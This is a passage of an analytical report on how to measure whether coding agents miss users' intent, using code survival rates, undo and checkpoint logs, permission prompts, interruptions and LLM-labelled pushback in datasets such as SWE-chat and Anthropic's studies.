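Coding efficiency counts lines that the agent later overwrote in its denominator, while survival rate leaves them out. Suppose that in the pagination session the agent first wrote 60 lines of infinite scroll. After the developer complained, it replaced 50 of them with 40 lines of page controls, and she deleted the other 10 scrolling lines by hand. The agent wrote 100 lines in total, 50 remained before her deletion, and 40 reached the commit. Its coding efficiency is 40% (40 of 100) and its survival rate is 80% (40 of 50).

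If she had written the page controls herself, both rates would have been zero. The agent misread the same word in both versions, but the survival rate is 80% if the agent made the repair and zero if she did. Misses that the agent fixes on request lower coding efficiency more than they lower the survival rate. Baumann and colleagues write that agents typically overwrite their own lines because the user has pushed back. However, an agent also lowers its efficiency when it drafts a function, sees a test fail and rewrites the function before the user has looked at it.

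Comparing lines also has limits. The correction to the archive list would count as one overwritten line, just like a changed comment. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats agent code as lost when a developer rewrites it in a different form or in another file, even though its substance may survive. If the developer and the agent edit the same file at the same time, the replay can credit lines to the wrong author.

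Tracking lines after the commit, for instance to find out how much agent code is left after a month, is even harder because developers rebase their work (reapply commits on top of newer ones) and squash several commits into one. Entire says it doesn't offer durable attribution for single lines because lines shift, split and merge during such operations. Its command for tracing a line labels the whole commit that introduced it, so a line the developer edited by hand inside an agent's commit still appears as AI work. Git AI, a competing tool, records authorship after each of the agent's edits and shell commands. The vendor claims in its documentation that this attribution is never lost in a rebase or squash.

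### How much agent code survives

In SWE-chat's September 2026 release, 59.4% of the code agents wrote survived into commits. Agents overwrote 8.1% and humans deleted 29.8%, which leaves about 2.7% that humans overwrote. Excluding the code that agents overwrote, the survival rate is roughly 65%.

Humans deleted about eleven agent-written lines for every one they rewrote. Edit distance works best for small repairs to text that stays in place, and such repairs are a small part of what people do to agents' code in this data. The deletions are hard to interpret because Baumann and colleagues count agent-written code as deleted when the human decides not to commit it, and people have many reasons not to commit code. A developer may ask for a quick script to check something, run it once and leave it out of the commit, although it did exactly what she meant.

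For the first release, in April 2026, Baumann and colleagues also compared two kinds of session. They call a session vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, and collaborative coding if it wrote some of them but less than 99%. They excluded sessions in which humans wrote all the committed code.

| April 2026 release | Both modes | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
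| Reached the commit (coding efficiency) | 44.3% | 38.2% | 59.0% |
| Agent overwrote | 9.3% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| Human overwrote (the remainder) | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Human deleted | 42.2% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Survival rate | 50.3% | 44.1% | 64.6% |

Vibe coders keep more of the code that agents write, but this may not mean that agents understand them better. Baumann and colleagues warn against reading the gap as cause and effect, because the higher survival may come from better-targeted output or from users who look less closely. If two developers receive the same 100 lines, and one reads them and removes 40 while the other commits everything unread, their survival rates are 60% and 100%.

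Part of the gap also follows from how the modes are defined. If a developer replaces five of an agent's 100 lines with her own, 95% of the committed code is the agent's, so her session counts as collaborative. Vibe coding therefore excludes most sessions in which people rewrote much of the output. This effect is probably small, since human overwriting differs by only 1.8 points between the modes. Deletions differ by 16 points, and deleting any number of lines leaves the mode unchanged if the developer adds none of her own.

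In the September release, commits from vibe coding introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 added lines, against 0.15 for collaborative coding, according to a program that scans code for known risky patterns. So the code that people kept at a higher rate was worse by this measure. But vibe coders weren't accepting everything, because they pushed back in conversation about as often as other users. Both findings would fit if vibe coders scrutinized the code less but paid close attention to what the finished program does. In that case, the survival rate would miss faults that only a reader of the code would find.

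### From 44% to 59% in five months

Baumann and colleagues don't name a cause for the 15-point rise in coding efficiency between the April and September releases.

The shift to vibe coding cannot by itself explain the rise in efficiency. Vibe coding has the higher efficiency of the two modes, and it became more common over the period, reaching more than half of sessions in recent months. But the September figure for all sessions (59.4%) is higher than the April figure for vibe coding alone (59.0%), so the total could not have risen that far at April rates even if every developer had switched. Giving the two modes equal weight at their April rates would produce only 48.6%. Efficiency must therefore also have risen within at least one of the modes.

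Better agents could explain the change, but so could differences in which developers and sessions were counted. Claude Code's share of the data fell from about 85% to 69% as developers with other tools joined. The new developers work on different projects and may commit more often, or check less. The rates also depend on which sessions the researchers can use. For the April analysis, they kept only the 48.6% of sessions whose lines they could match clearly to a commit. If the easily matched sessions differed in kind in September, the rate could have changed without any change in what developers kept.

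The new sessions also differ from the old ones by more than the pooled figures show. SWE-chat grew from almost 6,000 sessions to almost 18,000, so about two-thirds of the September data is new. If the old sessions kept their 44.3% and each session counts equally, the new ones must average about 67% to bring the total to 59.4%, which is over 20 points higher than the old ones. This estimate is rough, because long sessions contain more lines.

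A software company can easily produce such jumps in its own data by changing how it counts. In July 2026, GitHub announced in *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* that reports for Copilot's command-line tool now include the number of suggested lines, which had always appeared as 0. In newer versions of the tool, GitHub also stopped counting the same edit twice, once as suggested and once as accepted. A customer who compared June with August might have seen a large change in the agent's reported output that came entirely from these changes in counting. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* calls such counts "directional" and notes that they can vary between editors and versions.

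Survival rates are therefore a poor basis for comparing agents unless the developers, projects and counting rules stay the same. To test whether a new model is better at doing what users mean, a team should follow the same people on the same projects or assign versions at random. A change of three or four points in a growing pool of users is very weak evidence, because the rate in the best public dataset changed by 15 points and nobody has separated the causes.

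### Ways of taking work back

Undoing looks like a clearer signal than editing, because the user removes the agent's work instead of adjusting it. But users of coding agents can remove work in several ways, which leave different traces.

| How the user takes work back | What a product can log | What escapes the log |
|---|---|---|
| Undo button or command | The command, its time, and the edits it reversed | Changes made outside the agent's editing tools |
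| Checkpoint restore | The restore, the point chosen, and whether it covered files, conversation or both | Most changes by shell commands and helper agents |
| Version-control revert | A new commit that reverses an earlier one | Uncommitted work thrown away in the user's own terminal |
| Request to the agent | The user's message and the agent's actions in reply | The reason, unless the user gives it |

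*Undo commands.* *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes two undo methods in OpenDev, an agent that runs in a terminal. In the first, the program lists every file operation in which the agent creates, changes or deletes a file, and a single command reverses them. Because this list covers only operations through the agent's own tools, OpenDev also saves a snapshot of the project in a hidden repository at every step that changes files. Its undo command compares the current files with the snapshot and restores the ones that differ. The first method would record an undo as a list of reversed operations, and the second would record it as a set of restored files.

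A checkpoint is a saved state that the user can return to. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves one before each user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the latest 100. A user can restore the files, the conversation or both. The restore doesn't reverse changes made through shell commands or most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for parts of a job. It also skips files that are links to other files. A user may therefore get only part of her project back and repair the rest by hand, so one decision to undo can appear as a restore followed by a series of edits.

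Restoring the conversation also puts the user's old prompt back into the input field, where she can edit it before sending it again. Her edits could be useful evidence. If she changes "add pagination" to "add pagination with numbered pages", the added words show what the agent missed. A product that logs only the number of restores doesn't record these edits.

Git, the version control system that most programmers use to track changes, has a command that reverses an earlier commit by adding a new one, which leaves a public and fairly reliable record. Other Git commands discard uncommitted changes and leave nothing in the project's shared history. If the developer types one of these commands in her own terminal, the agent's transcript doesn't contain it either. SWE-chat would show the missing lines as human deletions if she later committed something else from the session, and would omit the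 session if she didn't.

A developer can also ask the agent to undo a change, for example by writing "put it back the way it was". In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues label such a message a rejection, but they also give that label to a plain "no" or "that's wrong", so the number of rejections is not the number of undos. If the agent complies by editing the file, the removed lines count as overwritten by the agent. If it runs a Git command instead and the replay doesn't include that command, the same lines would look like human deletions.

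### Are there any public undo rates?

Few measurements of undoing are public, and none of the sources above gives a rate of undos or restores per turn or per session. Microsoft's guide describes what VS Code can count but reports no counts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* says users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so operations, but gives no data to support this.

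The closest study, *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026), examines whether recovery works once someone tries it. Hapuarachchi searched public sources on 50 systems for running agents, including 26 coding tools. Language models graded the evidence for eight recovery mechanisms, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label. For 15 systems, a public report described someone using rollback or undo in real work, but the user recovered fully in only one case. Of 27 reports of resuming from a checkpoint after a crash or a pause, one described a full recovery.

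These numbers are not failure rates, because most of the reports are GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks and have no reason to file when an undo works. Each mechanism in each system also had at most one graded report. The individual cases are more informative than the totals. A user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, a revert removed the main agent's edits but left those of its subagents.

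Someone who has lost work to an undo command will probably stop using it and repair files through Git or by hand. The product's undo rate could then fall even if the agent misunderstands them as often as before.

### Actions that stay done

All four methods work best on files, but agents also send messages, change databases, publish software and call paid services. Reversing such an action takes a second action in the outside system, such as refunding a payment, which researchers call compensation. None of the 38 working systems that Hapuarachchi examined could do this for an agent's actions, though two cleaned up some of their own records after a failed step. Otherwise, the systems relied on asking for permission beforehand and restoring local files.

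Some external actions can't be reversed. If the recipe site's agent sends a test newsletter to 3,000 subscribers, the owner can send an apology but can't unsend the newsletter. The log therefore contains no undo, and a team that ranked failures by undo rate would put this one at the bottom, below minor mistakes such as a misnamed variable.

Whether an action can be undone may also depend on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes of reversibility, using rules based partly on the details of each call. Their experiments with files, Git, a database and web browsers showed that recovery depended on whether the earlier state had been saved, what had changed since, and the method the user chose to restore it. For example, an overwritten file is easy to restore if a snapshot exists and nobody has edited the file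 since.

The classes are still uncertain. The labels supplied with the tools disagreed with Waghmare and Sufi's own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, and a reviewer working with AI help matched their ratings on only 75 of 148. An analyst could use such a list to calculate undo rates only for actions that users could undo. Until the ratings are more dependable, it would be safer to calculate the rate only for file edits that a snapshot covers, and to say so.

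### Why people change or remove the output

Even a complete record of edits and undos would mix several motives. On the recipe site they might look like this:

| Reason | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed intent | She wanted numbered pages and got infinite scroll | She restates or explains her first request |
| Faulty code | Page two repeats the recipes from page one | An error or failed test, and no change in what she asks for |
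| Taste | She renames `r` to `recipe` | The program behaves the same before and after |
| Exploration | She tries numbered pages, then a "load more" button, and keeps one | She says she wants to compare, or returns to the first version later |
| Changed mind | She sees the numbered pages she asked for and now prefers infinite scroll | Her new request contradicts one that the agent had fulfilled |

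Faulty code is also a missed intent in the broad sense, since nobody wants a bug. The separate row is useful because the remedies differ. An agent that misread the request needs to understand users better or ask a question, while one that understood it but made a slip needs to program better. The reversed comparison in the archive list could be either kind of error, and the agent's own summary might show which. If the agent reported listing the recipes updated within the past year, it misread the request. If it reported listing out-of-date recipes, it understood her and wrote the comparison the wrong way round.

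Running the code before and after an edit would identify most edits made for taste, and test results and error messages would identify many faults. Exploration is harder to recognise because it produces the same events as failure. Anthropic recommends checkpoints for trying out alternatives as well as for recovering from mistakes, so a user who restores three times in an afternoon may be working as the designers intended. It would help to know whether she ever returned to a version she had abandoned, because people seldom go back to something that was simply wrong.

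To tell a missed intent from a changed mind, an analyst has to work out what the user wanted when she made her request. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, uses a relevant method for reading those sessions. The reader starts at the end of the session and notes what the user reverted, redid and kept, and what she asked for late but could have asked for early. The reader then goes through the session in order and labels the user's response to each piece of work. A late request that she could have made at the start, such as the one for numbered pages, suggests an intention she had all along, while a request that makes sense only after seeing the result suggests a new one.

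Such judgements are difficult even when the whole session is available. Baumann and colleagues sorted users into types, including "expert nitpickers", who correct details but keep the same goal, and "mind changers", who change the goal. Two human readers agreed on 71 of 90 sessions, and the language model chosen to label the full dataset matched the agreed human labels 69% of the time. In the April release, mind changers accounted for 5% of vibe coding sessions and 10% of the others. Changed goals may therefore explain only a minority of edits, although a single label per session hides users who changed their minds once but were otherwise consistent.

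The most direct way to find out why a user undid a change is to ask. After a small random share of undos, a product could show one question with the five reasons as possible answers. The answers could still be wrong, because a user who changed her mind may sincerely remember wanting the new version all along.

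## Interruptions and approvals while an agent works

A user can object while an agent is still working, either by refusing an action the agent asks permission to take or by stopping the agent altogether. Both look like good evidence that the agent missed her intent, because she objects at the moment it does something she doesn't want. But the product's settings largely determine whether the agent asks permission, so the same objection may be logged as a refusal, as an interruption, or not at all.

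### How settings change the record

In Claude Code, a permission mode sets which actions the agent can take without asking. In the recipe session, the agent began to install a code library that the site's owner didn't want. Based on Anthropic's documentation of the modes, that mistake could play out in five ways.

| Permission mode | What happens when the agent wants the library | How she can object |
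|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code stops and asks her | She refuses |
| Accept edits | File edits go ahead, but the installation still needs her permission | She refuses |
| Plan | The agent proposes its changes and edits nothing until she approves | She rejects the plan, if it mentions the library |
| Auto | A second model reviews the installation in her place | She interrupts, if she is watching |
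| Bypass permissions | The installation starts at once | She interrupts, if she is watching |

A user can interrupt the agent in any mode, but she rarely needs to in Manual mode because the agent waits for her approval at most steps that matter.

For each permission decision, Anthropic's monitoring reference lists a logged outcome (accept or reject) and a source: the settings, a hook (a script that runs automatically at set points), or the user. User rejections and aborts have separate source values. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar event in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The event records whether an action was approved, denied or aborted, and whether the settings or the user decided.

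An approval rate means little unless we know whether the user or the settings approved each action. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions. The settings allow 900 without a prompt, and the user approves 97 of the other 100. She approved 97% of the prompts, but a team that counts every accepted action will report 99.7%.

### Experienced users interrupt more often

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. Users with around 10 sessions of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Use of full auto-approval, with no manual approval of actions, also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

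People who trust the agent more also stop it more, which Anthropic's researchers explain as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely have a reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, and they may have a better sense of when to do so. Approving every step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. On Anthropic's public API, Claude estimated that 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

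A rough calculation shows how much the change of mode would have to explain. Let a be the interruption rate in sessions with manual approval and b the rate in fully auto-approved ones, and suppose that neither rate changes with experience. If all sessions have the same number of turns, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 5% for new users

0.6a + 0.4b = 9% for experienced users

The solution is a = 1% and b = 21%. The switch to auto-approval could therefore account for the whole rise only if people interrupted auto-approved turns about twenty times as often as other turns. That is possible, but the difference is so large that something else probably contributes. Anthropic did not publish interruption rates by mode, and the calculation leaves out users who auto-approved particular commands but not everything.

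Some of the rise may come from the kind of person who keeps using the product. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. The curve therefore compares very heavy users with everyone who tried the product, including people who soon gave up on it. Differences in experience complicate the other signals in much the same way.

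### Does the agent fail experienced users more?

The rate may also rise because the agent makes more mistakes on experienced users' work. Anthropic's researchers allow for this in a footnote, noting that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input.

Later data is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, judged whether the session succeeded, and looked for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests or a commit. Novices' sessions succeeded with such evidence 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison holds the kind of work, its estimated value and the month constant.

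However, expertise at a task differs from experience with the product. A senior engineer who asks her first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, even if she has used Claude Code for a year. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) looks at length of use directly and finds that longer-standing users of Claude attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get successful responses. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the advantage at about four percentage points after statistical controls. That result concerns conversations with Claude, not coding sessions, so neither study directly measures how well a coding agent serves users who have experience with it. Both still suggest that it doesn't serve them worse.

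Success rates can't rule out more misses along the way. A user who stops the unwanted installation after ten seconds may still finish with a working site, and the session then counts as a success partly because she interrupted. The expertise rating is also a flawed test because one of its three ingredients is whether the user tends to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct the user, so people who correct the agent a lot are more likely to receive a high rating.

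The expertise study also suggests a duller reason for more interruptions. A typical prompt from a novice sets off about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert about twelve. If users interrupted 5% of five-action turns, and each action carried the same chance of an interruption, they would interrupt

1 − 0.95^(12/5) ≈ 12%

of twelve-action turns, which is more than the whole rise to 9%. With Anthropic's controls for task, occupation and model, each step up the scale adds only 9% more actions, or 41% from novice to expert. The same formula then gives about 7%, half of the rise. Both estimates use expertise in place of experience, so they are only rough. If they are anywhere near right, experienced users may see more turns go wrong simply because each turn contains more work, while the agent makes no more mistakes per action.

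Anthropic's own staff showed the opposite trend between August and December 2025, when their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session and the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They gained experience in those months, but the agent also improved, and an intervention may not mean the same as an interruption. Looser supervision and longer turns seem to explain the rise from 5% to 9% better than the idea that the agent understands experienced users less well. Interruption rates broken down by permission mode and by number of actions would settle most of the question.

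### Why people interrupt

The shares below are based on how Claude sorted the interruptions that Anthropic sampled. The last column is each share multiplied by 9%, the interruption rate for experienced users.

| Reason for the interruption | Share of interruptions | Share of experienced users' turns |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | 2.9% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | 1.5% |
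| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% | 0.6% |
| The user wanted to take the next step herself, such as testing | 7% | 0.6% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | 0.5% |
| Reasons that Anthropic did not list | 32% | 2.9% |

The first row is the closest match to missed intent, and it gives 0.09 × 0.32, or about 3% of turns. This assumes that experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons as everyone else. The published table doesn't separate experienced users from new ones, who might be quicker to stop an agent just because it is slow.

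Even the 3% combines two different problems. Suppose the agent tries to start the recipe site with an old database password, and the owner stops it to supply the new one. The agent had the right goal but lacked a fact. If she stops it because it is building infinite scroll, it has misinterpreted her request. Both interruptions belong in the first row. An analyst can't set aside every case of missing information either, because some of that information is about what the user wants. For example, the owner never told the agent to avoid new libraries, but installing one still went against what she meant.

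Other rows may contain missed intents too. If a developer asks for a one-column database change and the agent starts a full migration, her interruption could easily be counted under "excessive". If half of the first row concerns missing facts and no other row contains a miss, interruptions reveal missed intent in 1.4% of turns. If the first two rows and all the unlisted reasons are misses, the figure is 7.3%. The published table can't narrow this range much.

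The user's next message is often better evidence of what went wrong than the interruption itself. Baumann and colleagues give an example from SWE-chat in which a developer asked the agent to update a README, a project's introductory file. The agent started running installation commands, so the developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The repeated request added no information and didn't change the goal, so the agent already had what it needed and did something else. If the second message had contained a password, the same interruption would have suggested that the agent lacked something it needed.

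### Fewer questions in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues calculated the same rates for the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, which provides an outside check. Users interrupted in about 4.5% of turns overall, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the committed code the agent wrote.

The two sources differ on whether agents ask for clarification more often than users interrupt them. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's data, the agent asked more often than users interrupted, and the difference grew with the complexity of the task. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked a question in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that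 their rate of clarifying questions was so much lower than Anthropic's, and they don't explain the difference.

Part of the gap probably comes from how clarification questions are counted. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a question with a set of possible answers. Agents in SWE-chat called this tool 8,601 times over roughly 229,000 prompts, or about 3.8 times per 100 prompts, which is near the published rate. An agent can also end its turn by asking a question in ordinary text, such as "Would you prefer numbered pages or infinite scroll?", and a count of tool calls would miss it.

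Anthropic seems to count more kinds of stop than SWE-chat does. Claude sorted the agent's own stops by reason, and 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to ask for credentials or access, and 11% to get approval. If the same mix applied to the most complex tasks, the agent would stop to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only about 2% of their turns, below SWE-chat's rate.

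The tasks differ as well. SWE-chat's figure averages everything developers typed, including short requests to commit or explain something, and its median turn took about 20 seconds, compared with 45 in Anthropic's data. The agent in SWE-chat asked a question in 6.8% of turns when developers wanted code, but in only 2.7% when they wanted it to explain or test code. Newer models are a less likely cause of the gap, because the rates in SWE-chat stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026.

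SWE-chat's interruption rate of 4.5% of turns may be too low. The sessions missing because they had no commit probably include some in which the user stopped the agent and gave up. Among the 50 captured sessions with the lowest success ratings, an interruption that ended the session early was one of the most common failures. If abandoned sessions made up a tenth of all turns and users interrupted 20% of those turns, the full rate would be about 6%.

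Refused plans, by contrast, may inflate SWE-chat's interruption rate. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last call presented a finished plan for approval, although such calls make up only 0.1% of all calls. Baumann and colleagues take this to mean that users often redirect the agent just before it starts changing code. Another company might record the same act as a rejected plan instead of an interruption. Without those turns, the rate would be about 3.8%.

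### Questions in place of interruptions

By asking a good question, an agent can avoid both misunderstanding the user and being interrupted as a result. If the agent had asked the site's owner which kind of pagination she wanted, it would not have built infinite scroll.

Suppose users make 100 requests that could each mean two things. The agent guesses the right meaning for 60 and the wrong one for 40, and users interrupt it on 10 of those 40. A new version asks what the user means on a random half of the requests and always gets a clear answer. It now guesses wrong on 20, and users interrupt it on 5 of them. Wrong guesses and interruptions have both halved, but a team that tracked only interruptions would miss that users also had to answer 50 questions, 30 of them about requests the agent would have guessed correctly.

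In published data, the rates of agent questions and user interruptions tend to rise together, because the agent has more to ask about and the user has more to object to on difficult tasks. In SWE-chat, requests to write code led to more questions and interruptions than requests to explain or test it. A team can tell whether questions are replacing interruptions, or the reverse, only by comparing versions of an agent on similar tasks.

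Questions are also weak evidence of how well an agent understands its user. Anthropic's researchers warn that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent may ask because the request was ambiguous, because it failed to read a file that contained the answer, or because its training penalised wrong guesses more heavily than questions.

### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts produce far more data than interruptions, but most of the responses are approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

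A high share of approvals may mean that the agent proposes sensible actions. Anthropic says that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands. A high share may also reflect approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

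The decline within a session is consistent with fatigue. The low starting point is harder to interpret, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also published the result as part of its argument for replacing the prompts. Still, the result shows that a refusal rate may be a poor measure of how many proposed actions are unwanted. If real users noticed every unwanted action and refused nothing else, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 3% of the proposed actions were unwanted. If they noticed only 13.6% of the unwanted actions, the same refusal rate would mean that 22% of the proposed actions were unwanted.

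Users also approve actions for reasons that have little to do with what they meant. The owner of the recipe site allowed both edits that built infinite scroll. Changing two files in her own project was harmless, and she could undo it, so she had no reason to refuse. Her approval only gave the agent permission to make the edits, so the company couldn't tell from it whether they would give her numbered pages.

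Many users now see fewer permission prompts or none. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. An approval rate therefore covers only the users who still get prompts and the commands that their rules don't allow automatically.

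Response time might separate some careful approvals from reflexive ones. Anthropic's monitoring tools can record how long each action waited for the user's permission. Someone who approves a forty-line command in half a second hasn't read it. A long wait is less informative, since the user may have been reading the command or doing something else.

Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent would build, so users can compare it with what they meant much more easily than they can a single command. The owner of the recipe site would probably have noticed the words "infinite scroll" in a plan.

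But 39% doesn't measure how often Claude missed the user's intent either. A user who declines a plan stays in plan mode and can tell Claude what to change, so she may be refining a plan that was correct but incomplete. She may also have learned what she wanted by reading it. An approved plan may have missed her intent at first, because Claude Code lets her open the plan in a text editor and correct it before approving it. A product that logs only the decision would record the corrected plan as an ordinary approval.

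### When automatic review became the default

For most of Claude Code's history, new users saw approval prompts by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced automatic review as an optional preview, describes the default at the time as requiring approval for every file write and shell command. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode. The current documentation lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, and an update of 22 October announces the same default for most other Claude apps.

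The change affects every signal in this section. Users in auto mode see few permission prompts, so they have few chances to refuse. The remaining prompts include those users specifically asked to keep, which probably concern riskier actions. So if the refusal rate rises from 3% to 10% after August, the agent's behavior may not have changed.

The auto-approval rate also no longer measures trust, because since August new users have had to change a setting to get approval prompts, rather than to let Claude run freely. Even before then, Anthropic's researchers suspected that some of the rise from 20% to 40% came from people adjusting the product to their taste. People who had chosen another default keep it, so the sessions still in Manual mode increasingly come from users who prefer to approve actions themselves.

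The agent is also likely to ask fewer questions. According to the documentation, auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions". The agent may then guess when it would once have asked, and some of those guesses will be wrong.

The effect on interruptions is harder to predict. People who would have refused an action now have to interrupt, which should push the rate up, especially among new users. Under the earlier calculation's extreme assumption that only the permission mode matters, using auto-approval everywhere would raise the rate to 21%. But Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets people leave the agent running for hours, and they can't interrupt it while they are away, which could lower the rate.

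The change of default could help test Anthropic's explanation of the February figures. If new users interrupt less mainly because they approve each action first, people who joined just after 14 August should interrupt more than people who joined just before. But the agent also asks fewer questions in the new mode, so a rise could come from its wrong guesses rather than from the missing approval prompts. The SWE-chat data don't settle the question yet. The interruption rate stayed fairly stable through September, but that includes only a few weeks under the new default, and the developers it covers may have chosen their own settings long before.

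Under the new default, the agent no longer asks the owner of the recipe site to approve the library, which she would have refused. She can still stop the installation if she is watching. Otherwise, she will find the library when she comes back, and her first recorded objection will be the next message she types.

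## Corrections in the user's next message

Messages are usually more informative than clicks because users often write what they wanted. When the owner of the recipe site complained that she wanted numbered pages, her message showed both that the agent had misread "pagination" and what it should have built. If she had pressed an undo button instead, the log would show only that she didn't want the result.

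Many messages are less helpful than hers. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants about what they do when a conversation goes wrong. Many said they just repeat or rephrase the request. Others start a new conversation or finish the task themselves, and some know what they want but can't put it into words. A repeated request is still evidence of a problem, since people rarely ask again for something they already have. But a reader has to compare the two messages to notice the repetition.

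The amount of feedback also depends on the interface. In a second study, 20 people used both ChatGPT and a version with aids for giving feedback, and their feedback was more frequent and more useful with the aids. A company that makes complaining easier could therefore get more complaints without changing its model.

### How a judge labels the messages

SWE-chat has 229,000 prompts, too many to read by hand, so Baumann and colleagues had a language model label them. The model skips interruptions, which the agent's log already marks. For every other prompt, it receives the message and the whole conversation before it, because "use numbered pages" could be a correction or the next step in a plan. It returns a label and a reason of one or two sentences.

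| Label | What the user does | Example from the recipe site |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing context, clears up a misunderstanding or changes the requirements | "I meant numbered pages" |
| Rejection | Refuses or reverses the work without saying what she wants instead | "Undo that" |
| Failure report | Says that the result is broken | "Page two is blank" |
| Non-pushback | Gives the next task, asks a question or builds on the result | "Now add a search box" |

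When unsure, the judge is instructed to lean towards classifying the message as pushback if it contains words such as "wrong", "undo" or "you missed", and against it if the message reads like a new step with no negative reaction.

Corrections are the most useful class for studying intent, but they have the broadest definition. One example in the instructions is "on second thought, skip the tests". Here the user has changed their mind, so the message doesn't reveal a missed intent. A message that supplies a new database password doesn't reveal one either, if the agent had no way to find the password.

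Other papers define corrections differently. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for training coding agents, gives the example of a user who asks for a login page with a "remember me" option, gets it, and then asks for automatic login instead. It labels the second request neutral. It labels a pasted error message negative if the error came from running the agent's code, even when the user adds no comment. The user study in *SWE-WhatIf* does not count information that the agent could not have had as pushback, so the new password would be excluded, but it does count a question that doubts one of the agent's choices. SWE-chat's instructions list "why did you use a list here?" as non-pushback, though someone applying the *SWE-WhatIf* rules might read it as doubt.

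In ordinary chat, users may also complain when a system refuses a request, even if it interpreted the request correctly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in follow-up messages from WildChat and LMSYS, another collection of chatbot conversations, and then examined whether poorly written prompts or refusals could explain the negative feedback.

### How reliable are the labels?

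To test the judge, two of SWE-chat's researchers labelled ten messages and refined their written rules until they agreed on every one. Each then labelled the same 90 other messages alone. They chose the same label, out of four, for 80 of the 90 messages (88.9%), and agreed on whether a message was pushback for 85 (94.4%).

Two people would sometimes agree by luck, so Baumann and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which allows for this:

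κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance, and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.832 for the four labels and 0.888 for the simpler question of whether a message was pushback. These values are high, so people who know the rules can apply them consistently. But they can still agree on labels that have little to do with intent, for example if they both label a message a correction when the user had changed their mind.

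The judge did noticeably worse than the humans. The researchers discussed their disagreements and agreed on 100 reference labels. GPT-5.4 matched 74 of these on the four-way choice and 83 on the yes-or-no question. The published pushback rates come from a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, because every message comes with its whole conversation and running GPT-5.4 on the full dataset would have been expensive. Qwen3.5-9B matched 67 labels on the four-way choice and 79 on the yes-or-no question, so it got the yes-or-no answer wrong on about one message in five.

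How much this distorts the rate depends on the direction of the errors. The judge labelled 45.7% of prompts as pushback in the September release. If it is wrong on 21% of all messages, the true rate could be as low as 45.7 − 21, or about 25%, if every error is a false alarm, and as high as about 67% if every error is a missed objection. If the two kinds of error are equally common, they cancel out and 45.7% is right. The true rate is probably nearer the middle of this range than either extreme, but 100 reference labels are too few to estimate it precisely. Baumann and colleagues caution against taking the labels at face value.

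### Pushback after almost half of all prompts

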